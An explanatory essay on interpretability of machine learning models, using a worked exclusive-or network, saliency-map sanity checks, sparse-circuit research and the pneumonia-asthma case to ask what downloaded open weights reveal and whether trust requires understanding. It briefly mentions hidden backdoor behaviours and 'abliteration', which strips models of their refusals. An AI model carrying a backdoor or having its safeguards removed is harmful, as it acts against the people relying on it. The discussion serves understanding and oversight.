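# Interpretability of machine learning models and their representations, and what it means for trusting a downloaded model

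## What do you receive when you download a trained model?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit examples, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, credit scoring systems and chat assistants use such models. Nobody, including their makers, can fully explain why the largest models produce a particular output from a particular input. Interpretability researchers try to explain how models produce their outputs, or to build models simple enough for a person to follow directly.

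Companies, universities and individuals publish trained models as files, many of them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences and documentation, started from a corpus of 1,922,385 models on that site. Someone who downloads a model has every number that determines what it will do, but still cannot tell from those numbers how it will respond to an input that nobody has tried. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how both can be true.

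### A network with nine numbers

A model is a function: numbers go in, a calculation follows, numbers come out. (Software turns text or images into numbers first.) Two things determine the function. The architecture is the form of the calculation, meaning which quantities the model multiplies and adds, and in what order. The weights are the numbers that fill in the form. Here is a complete model with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1:

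h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, a function called "exclusive or". The example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville.

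This network has nine weights. Four multiply the inputs on their way to h1 and h2, and all four equal 1. Two are constants added at that stage, 0 and −1. Two more, 1 and −2, multiply h1 and h2 on their way to y, and the last is a constant of 0 added at y, which can be left out of the formula. (Textbooks call the added constants biases and only the multipliers weights, but here "weights" covers both.) The weights stay the same for every input, while the values of h1 and h2, called activations, change with the input and exist only while the model runs. A layer is a group of units that take in the same values and work in parallel, so h1 and h2 form a "hidden" layer and y forms the output layer. Without the max in the first two lines, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the best such sum outputs 0.5 for all four inputs.

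A person can read this network. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, the second responds only when both are on, and the output is the count, minus two when both are on. *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, gives an equally correct reading, "or" minus "and", because h1 − h2 equals 1 when at least one input is on and h2 equals 1 when both are.

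Either reading explains the four rows of the table, but the formula also gives the output for every other input. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It is 0 for any sum below 0, rises to 1 as the sum reaches 1, and then falls without limit. The input (3, 3) therefore produces −4. Someone who had only tested the four intended inputs and found the answers right would have no reason to expect that, but reading the weights would let them predict it without running the model. People hope to gain roughly this ability from interpreting larger models.

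The reading leans heavily on the weights being tidy, however. Consider this version:

h1 = max(0, 0.8·x1 + 0.8·x2)

h2 = max(0, 1.6·x1 + 1.6·x2 − 1.6)

y = 1.25·h1 − 1.25·h2

The second network gives the same output as the first for every input, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 and 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But h1 no longer counts anything, and the "minus two" no longer appears in the last line, so a reader has to multiply through to recover it. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose whole numbers by hand, and they warn that the usual training procedure would rarely find such a clean solution.

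### Where the numbers come from

That procedure, gradient descent, can be followed for a single weight. Suppose that the first network is complete except that its last multiplier, w, is −1 instead of −2. It now outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), where the correct output is 0, but its other three outputs are correct. The output for (1, 1) is 2 + w, so the squared error, averaged over the four examples, is (2 + w)²/4. At w = −1 the slope of that error is 0.5, so raising w increases the error and lowering it reduces the error. Gradient descent moves w a little way down the slope. With a step size of 0.5, w goes from −1 to −1.25, then to about −1.44, and so on towards −2. In real training, all the weights start from small random values and change together over a very large number of steps.

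The training examples specify what the output layer should produce but not what a hidden layer should do, as *Deep Feedforward Networks* points out. The procedure settles on whatever use of the hidden layers happens to reduce the error. Nobody decided that h2 should mean "both", so someone who later opens the file has no designer to ask about it. The file also stores only the final weights, so that person can't tell from a weight of −2 which examples led to it.

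Language models are much larger than the network above, which takes up 18 bytes at two bytes per number, a common way to store weights. A language model with 8 billion weights, modest by current standards, takes up 16 gigabytes. A person reading one weight per second without sleeping would need about 250 years to finish. Such a model splits text into fragments called tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Each run produces new activations in dozens of layers, each thousands of numbers wide.

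Training at this scale is expensive, so most people who publish models start from an existing one. A base model is trained from scratch on broad data, which for a language model is usually a very large body of text. A fine-tune is a base model that someone has trained further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, for example to make it answer questions, write in a certain style, or refuse certain requests. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and yields a file as large as the original.

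An adapter is a smaller alternative, a set of added weights that changes what the base model does without changing the original weights. The common kind works on one grid of weights at a time. For a grid of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the adapter adds the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. People share adapters as separate files, but an adapter does nothing on its own and must be loaded with the base model it was trained on.

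A downloaded model may thus be the work of several developers. In the corpus behind *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 29.6% of models had a tag naming their base model. Uploaders fill in that tag themselves, so the true share of derived models is probably higher. Some derivatives are made to remove behavior that the original developers trained into the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", which modifies a model so that it stops refusing requests, and reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

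### What is in the download

The weight files take up nearly all the space. They label each block of numbers with its place in the calculation (which layer and which step), but not with its purpose. A short configuration file specifies the architecture, including the number of layers, their width and the operations used. Other files list the tokens and the rules for splitting text into them. There is usually a README, which Hugging Face calls a model card, where the makers describe the model in as much or as little detail as they like, and there may be a licence. A user with adequate hardware can run the model using these files and free software, without further contact with its makers.

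The user typically gets no information about how the weights were produced. *Instella* (2025), the report on a family of small language models, notes that the developers of most openly released models do not disclose the training data, the pipeline that processed it or the settings of the training run. The user also typically gets no record of the developers' decisions, such as what they filtered out of the data, which behaviour they rewarded, and which failures they saw in testing and accepted. No file would list a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern.

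Some releases are more complete. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models whose developers published the training and evaluation code and identified the version of every training dataset they used. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) surveys the documentation of 41 language models. It classes 14 as open source or reproducible, in roughly this sense, and the other 27 as open weights, meaning that the developer published the weights but gave limited access to the rest. Because the survey selected its models, these figures do not give the proportion among all models.

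### Three kinds of opacity

Publishing a model does not address every reason it might be opaque to someone. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three such reasons. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state hides how the model works for commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is the reader's lack of skill, since most of the people a model affects are not trained to read code and mathematics. The third is the scale and character of the computation. A model that fits its weights to data in thousands of dimensions may not work in steps that correspond to human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may fail to follow it.

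Publishing the weights removes only part of the secrecy, because the data, the training code and the decisions usually remain secret. A release like Apertus discloses much more, but it doesn't reduce the other two kinds of opacity. Lack of skill can be remedied. Someone who has never seen the expression max(0, x) can learn it in a minute and then read the nine-number network. That minute of learning won't let them read 8 billion weights, and neither will a doctorate, at least not directly. The untidy version of the small network suggests that size is only part of the problem. It has few numbers and trivial arithmetic, yet its units no longer correspond to anything a person would naturally name.

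### The open-weights letter of July 2026

These distinctions bear on a claim that many technology companies have endorsed. On July 24, 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. The letter appears on Microsoft's page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 in *Fortune* on the first day, PPC Land reported 77 a few days later, consistent with CBS News's "more than 70", and Microsoft put the total above 270 by August 3. The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Many of them sell chips, hosting or software for running open-weight models and have a commercial interest in the outcome.

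The letter states that open models "broaden defensive capability, increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered", but it does not define transparency. It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine how open models behave, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.

Downloading a model's weights gives you useful access to it. You can test a fixed copy as often as you like, record its activations, change a weight and see what happens, and give the identical file to a second team to check the result, all without needing the developer's permission. If you can only send queries to a company's server, you see just the outputs and cannot be sure that the model is the same one as last week.

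Weights are harder to understand than source code, so the letter's comparison to the open-source software movement of the 1980s makes open weights seem more transparent than they are. Programmers write source code in a language made for people to read, with names and comments that explain what each part is for. Weights are closer to the compiled program that a machine executes, but a compiled program is at least made from a readable original. Weights have no such original, only the training code and data used to produce them, which most open-weight releases do not include.

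Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release to settle such questions. He did not address the letter's sentence about transparency. Neither the letter nor his reply cites a case in which outsiders found a fault in a model by examining its weights.

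## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

The open-weights letter leaves "transparency" undefined, which is not unusual. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and that the word covered several different ideas. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) still described papers with "explainability" in the title that were really about interpretability, and vice versa. The definition matters because a model can be interpretable in one sense and opaque in another.

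### The main definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. This covers almost any helpful account of a model, including one that somebody else worked out afterwards. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, uses a narrower definition based on how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A bank customer might understand why a model refused her loan without knowing how it treats other applicants.

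Kim and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), instead judge interpretability by whether a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can test it by showing people new inputs and counting their correct guesses. But people can learn to predict a model's decisions without knowing how it works, as they do after using the same spam filter for years.

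Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that one definition can serve every field, but she usually calls a model interpretable when its designers have restricted its form, for example to a few rules or a short sum of points, so that people can follow the model itself. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, turns her view into a definition in which a model is interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process from the model alone, without a separate summary.

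*Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) reports an older definition by Rüping with three components: accuracy, understandability and efficiency. Rüping included accuracy because anyone can write a simple rule that has nothing to do with the data. Efficiency refers to the time a user needs to understand the model. Without the efficiency criterion, every model would count as interpretable, since a person with unlimited time could work through any calculation, including one with 8 billion weights.

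The time limit seems right, but accuracy seems misplaced, because a person can understand a bad model, and often has to understand it to find out that it is bad. A workable definition of interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand, in reasonable time, how a model produces its outputs. This definition keeps Rüping's time limit and Leblanc's "given person".

Some of the remaining confusion is only about words. Bibal and Frénay treat "understandability" and "comprehensibility" as synonyms of interpretability. They separate these from justifiability, usability and acceptability, which are different properties that depend on interpretability. For example, an expert must understand a model before judging whether it is justifiable, meaning that it agrees with existing medical knowledge. They also hold that a model must be interpretable to be acceptable, but that interpretability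 may not be enough.

That last claim is doubtful if "acceptable" has its ordinary meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that people rely on postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance without explanations of individual outputs, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Millions of people also use chat assistants that nobody can fully explain.

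### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, both of which researchers had been calling interpretability. Transparency means understanding the model through its own mechanism. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's behaviour produced after training by a separate method.

He distinguished several ways for a model to be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. A person may be able to do this for one prediction but not for the whole model. For example, a decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints reaches any of them after ten yes-or-no questions. Most people could trace one path through this tree, but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

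A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The untidy version of the "exclusive or" network was simulatable but not decomposable, because its first hidden unit no longer counted anything. Lipton warned that even an intuitive meaning can be misleading. In a model that predicts flu from a weighted sum of patient characteristics, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

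Finally, a model has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure that produced it. Mathematicians can prove that training a simple weighted sum will arrive at a unique answer, but they have no such proof for deep networks. Rüping, however, held that understanding the learning process has no bearing on whether the resulting model is interpretable. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has to adopt Rüping's view, since the training run is over and mostly undocumented.

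Post-hoc explanations are more varied, and include sentences that a second model generates to justify the first model's output, pictures of what a hidden unit responds to, and lists of similar cases ("this tumour looks like these other tumours"). *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2018) divides them into those that explain what the model has learned in general and those that explain why it produced a particular output. Lipton observed that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc way. We give reasons for our decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may not be the one that produced the decision. He cited university admissions, where officials have credited "leadership" for choices that owed more to race or gender.

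### Four test cases

An ordered list of 5,000 rules can be hard to interpret even if each rule is in plain English, such as "if the patient is over 60 and smokes, predict high risk; otherwise go to the next rule". At ten seconds per rule, a person would need almost 14 hours to classify a patient who matches only the last one. Rule 4,000 is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it applies only to patients who matched none of the previous 3,999 rules. Lipton concluded that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

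A network with six weights can be very compact indeed. Let x be a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius:

h1 = max(0, x − 37)

h2 = max(0, 36 − x)

y = 2·h1 + 3·h2

The weights are 1, −37, −1, 36, 2 and 3. A nurse can read y as a score, with two points for each degree above 37 and three for each degree below 36. Leaving accuracy aside (the numbers are invented), this neural network is interpretable on any of the definitions above. Much of that depends on knowing what x measures. If x were "column 17" of an anonymised dataset, the nurse could still calculate y but not tell what it meant.

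A decision tree with three nodes has one test and two possible outcomes. Bibal and Frénay, citing a paper by Freitas, note that medical experts may reject such a tree because it is so simple, even though they understand it. This suspicion of simple models is sometimes misplaced. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate, from more than 130 factors, whether a person will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

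A lookup table stores an output for every possible input, like the four-row table for "exclusive or". With 30 yes-or-no inputs, it has just over a billion rows. A person with a search function can still find any row in a moment and so predict every output perfectly, which is all that Kim and colleagues ask for. But if you ask that person why the output is 1, they can only point to the row. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The table helps a little with that, since you can change one input and look up the neighbouring row, but it doesn't show any general pattern. A person who found the pattern could write it down as a shorter model of the same function, and most people would call that model the interpretable one.

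Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is interpreting it. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone making a decision at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours or days. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) adds that the observer's background knowledge and purpose matter too. For example, Rudin infers from the documentation for COMPAS that people could understand its formula if it were public. COMPAS may therefore be quite interpretable to the company that sells it, while the judge and the defendant see only a score.

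### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks people who make high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin's argument starts from what an explanation usually is: a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) likewise finds that the vast majority of work on explainable AI produces simplified approximations. If the simple model matched the black box completely, people could use it instead and nobody would need the black box. So if people do need the black box, the explanation must differ from it for some inputs. For those inputs, the explanation describes something the black box does not do, and the user can't tell which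 inputs they are. Rudin concludes that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a user cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either.

Most of this argument is hard to fault, but its last step is too hasty. People sensibly rely on medical tests with known error rates, and an explanation that is wrong in a tenth of unimportant cases might be good enough. But which cases the explanation gets wrong matters a great deal. If a downloaded model misbehaves on one input in a million, an explanation that omits the misbehaviour can still agree with the model 99.9999% of the time.

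An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and it can also agree with the model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin's example is again COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple weighted sum to its scores, found that the sum depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in all of her datasets, so a formula that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. She would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so outsiders can't read it to check whether it uses race.

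### Saliency maps

Some post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, are not second models. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin objects that such a map shows which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. She reproduces a dog photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

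Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and made new maps as they went. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should differ from the trained network's. The maps did change with plain gradients and with a method called GradCAM. With Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, they stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized.

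Other methods gave results that were harder to interpret. Maps from one method, Integrated Gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone judging by eye would have missed the change in the maps. But the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately when it took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

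The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images might be to blame. When a handwritten digit is the only thing in a picture, even a random network's map could reasonably highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the correct label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation did produce different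 maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the relevant photograph.

This shows that the method can respond to the model, although the evidence is mainly example maps. The result helps little with an ordinary photo classifier, where the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept the original tests' principle that a method cannot explain a model it ignores, and add that passing the tests proves little. Both papers are about image classifiers of the 2010s and provide no direct evidence about the methods researchers now use on language models.

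### Two replies to Rudin

Defenders of post-hoc methods can answer that an explanation only has to be right about the case it explains. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. As Mitros and Mac Namee describe it, LIME repeatedly changes one input, records the outputs, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near that input.

The tidy "exclusive or" network shows how well this can work. Near the input (0.2, 0.3) its output is simply x1 + x2, and near (1, 1) it is 2 − x1 − x2. Each formula is simpler than the network and matches it exactly on its own side of the line x1 + x2 = 1, although Rudin is correct that each differs from the network somewhere. The difficulty is knowing where a formula stops applying. In a large network, the regions where such a formula holds may be tiny, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can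 produce a very different saliency map.

Local explanations may be enough for a loan applicant who wants the reasons for one refusal. They are much less useful to someone who has downloaded a model and worries about inputs nobody has tried, because each explanation starts from an input somebody has already picked.

Rudin doubts another reply, that there may be no interpretable model to use instead. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance, and she gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She allowed that some high-stakes field might need a complete black box, but she had not come across such a field.

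Language is a harder case than the grid. The inputs are tokens rather than meaningful measurements, and nobody has a short list of rules sufficient for holding a conversation. Lipton warned in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks.

Leblanc argues that interpretable models and post-hoc explanations can be used together. Post-hoc methods can help answer questions that remain even when a person can read the model, such as which training examples influenced it most or what change to an input would reverse its output. He also argues that explanations are less risky when the model itself is interpretable. Combining the two is sensible for someone building a model, but a person who downloads a large language model has no readable version to fall back on.

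### Language models built to be interpretable

Some researchers have tried to build language models whose workings people can read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes small models trained on Python code. They are transformers, the usual architecture for language models. After every training step, the software set all but the largest values in each grid of weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, training has less opportunity to spread a single concept across many units.

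The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it with all the other units frozen at their average values. They called this part a circuit. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer detects quotation marks of either kind. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to predict the closing mark.

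Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, so that the model would close one bracket where it should close two. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The prediction used the same kind of inference as working out from nine weights that the input (3, 3) produces −4, but for a real, if small, language model.

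Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models can be both more capable and more interpretable, but the team has not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

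The researchers' understanding also has limits. They studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each. For now, these models are interpretable to specialists who can spend that much time on a simple circuit. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9 of them. The team also admits that a circuit's small size is only a rough indication that a person can understand it.

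*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights, which is close to what Lipton meant by decomposability. Its experiments covered one of OpenAI's sparse coding models, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models appeared to be individually explainable, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Explaining weights one at a time is not yet enough to understand the model, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

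### Where mechanistic interpretability fits

The OpenAI work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks and recover the algorithms inside them. Most of the field studies models that nobody designed to be readable. It falls on both sides of Lipton's division, which he said was not absolute. Its goal is transparency, because it looks for the actual mechanism, but its methods are post-hoc, because researchers apply them after training. Its account of a mechanism can be unfaithful, like any other explanation. Gao and colleagues warn that earlier methods get readable circuits by abstracting away computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect those abstractions as well as the model.

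Researchers can test such an account by intervening in the network. When Gao and colleagues froze all units outside a circuit at their average values, the model could still do the task, but performance fell sharply when they froze the circuit instead. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, although they note that this kind of freezing is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

The experiment in their paper most relevant to a downloaded model, which is almost certainly dense, is also the most preliminary. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's representation of the mark from double to single. When they carried this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely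 to close the quotation with a single mark.

The sparse partner is therefore a second, more readable model that imitates the first, which is what Rudin calls an explanation. Her argument applies here too, because wherever the two models differ, a person studying the sparse one will learn something false about the model they downloaded.

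## Why is interpretability wanted, and does trust require it?

A readable language model can cost far more to run than an ordinary one of similar ability, so people should have a good reason to insist on one. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need interpretability when they cannot fully write down what they want from a model. Training requires a goal expressed as a number, such as the average squared error. If that number captured everything people cared about, a good score would be enough to show that a model was good, and nobody would need to look inside it.

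They call the gap between the number and the real goal incompleteness, and they distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't calculate the effect of a requirement they left out. For example, a clinical model may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug. A bank may want its lending model to be fair but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode, or it may overlook a bias. For a complex task, engineers cannot list every situation in which the system might fail. Explanations are one way to make such omissions visible.

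Lipton similarly argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data doesn't reflect the consequences of using it. He found several aims in the literature, including trust, which he thought needed defining. Another is causality. Researchers hope that a model's associations, such as one between thalidomide and birth defects, will suggest causes that they can test by experiment. A third is transferability, which means that the model keeps working when conditions change, including when people react to the model itself. For instance, a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without becoming any more likely to repay.

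Some users want information rather than a decision. A student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper learns little from just the name of a conference. People also want decisions to be fair and open to challenge, which Lipton thinks requires explanations that someone could show to be false. These aims have different requirements. A list of similar past cases may be informative without showing how the model works, but it won't show whether the model will perform well when conditions change.

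### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe what happened. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of patient characteristics converted into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.)

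Another method in the project was less accurate but produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in slides from a talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

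The data recorded who died after the usual treatment, but the researchers wanted to know who was in danger without it. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, it would have withdrawn the care that made the risk low. The researchers avoided this by using logistic regression instead of the neural networks. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

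They also knew ways to correct a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the networks were trained on the same data. The 2015 paper calls this certain and the 2017 slides call it probable. A researcher can check this without examining the network's internals, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. But only someone who already suspects the asthma pattern would think of that test, and here the suspicion came from reading the rules.

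Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 patients. It has a curve for each characteristic, showing how risk varies with it, and adds up the values from these curves and ten terms for pairs of characteristics. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason.

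Editing such a model involves some guesswork. Setting the effect of asthma to zero removes a known error, but nobody can estimate the right value from the records, because they contain few asthmatic patients who went without prompt care. Every other patient's outcome also reflects some treatment, so curves that look normal may be similarly distorted. In later slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the usual care. The model is dangerous only when someone uses it to decide what care patients get, which is the kind of mismatch Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind.

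### Willingness to rely and justified confidence

People often say they want interpretability so they can trust a model. "Trust" can mean willingness to rely on something or justified confidence in it. A doctor impressed by an AUC of 0.86 might have relied on the pneumonia network with no good reason to think it safe for asthmatic patients. Another doctor might refuse to use a system with an excellent record because she dislikes computers. An explanation can make people more willing to rely on a model without giving them better reasons to. Lipton notes that a person may feel more at ease with a model she understands.

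He also points out that if trust only meant confidence in a model's accuracy, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Which cases the model gets wrong also matters. If it makes mistakes only where people would too, they lose nothing by handing it control, but if it fails on cases people find easy, someone should keep watching it.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses "trust" more strictly. He argues that people can rely on AI systems, which may be very reliable, but cannot trust them, because they cannot be trustworthy. In this sense, someone who downloads a model can at most trust the people who made it.

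Acting on a system's output may require a stricter standard than believing it, and a reliable system can still be unethical. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises an argument that doctors should not blindly follow a medical system's recommendation, even if the system is reliable enough for them to believe it.

### The argument from untested inputs

The main argument that justified confidence requires interpretability goes as follows:

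1. Testing a model shows how it responds to the inputs in the test.
2. In use, the model will receive other inputs.
3. Someone who understands the model's mechanism can work out how it will respond to those inputs.
4. Therefore, confidence in the model is justified only if someone understands its mechanism.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Step 4 assumes that understanding a model is the only way to use results on tested inputs to predict its behavior on untested ones, but step 3 presents it as just one way. The premises themselves are plausible. For example, the weights of the small "exclusive or" network did show how it treats inputs beyond the intended four.

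Statistical testing can also justify trust in a model, even if nobody knows how the model works. If a hospital tests a model on a random sample of its patients, and next year's patients are similar, the error rate in the sample is a good guide to next year's. This works for averages, but it fails when the new cases differ systematically from the old ones. The pneumonia network would have passed such a test. The patients in the test data had received the usual treatment, so predicting a low risk for asthmatics improved its score. Problems would have started when the hospital used the predictions to change the treatment.

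### Reliability without understanding

Doctors have had good reason to trust many treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Believing in a mechanism has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

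If models are like drugs, a hospital should test them where it intends to use them, compare them with the alternatives, and approve them for specific tasks. It should not choose a less accurate model just because people can understand it, since the extra errors would harm patients. One reply is that a patient's outcome also depends on what the doctor does with the prediction. A doctor might make better decisions with a somewhat less accurate prediction if they can see the basis for it. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly holds that opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines efforts to make sure a model works in new settings and to help clinicians make good decisions with models.

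The pneumonia case shows a danger of relying on trials alone. Reading one rule revealed the asthma problem without putting anyone at risk, whereas a trial of the neural network might have revealed it only after asthmatic patients had died.

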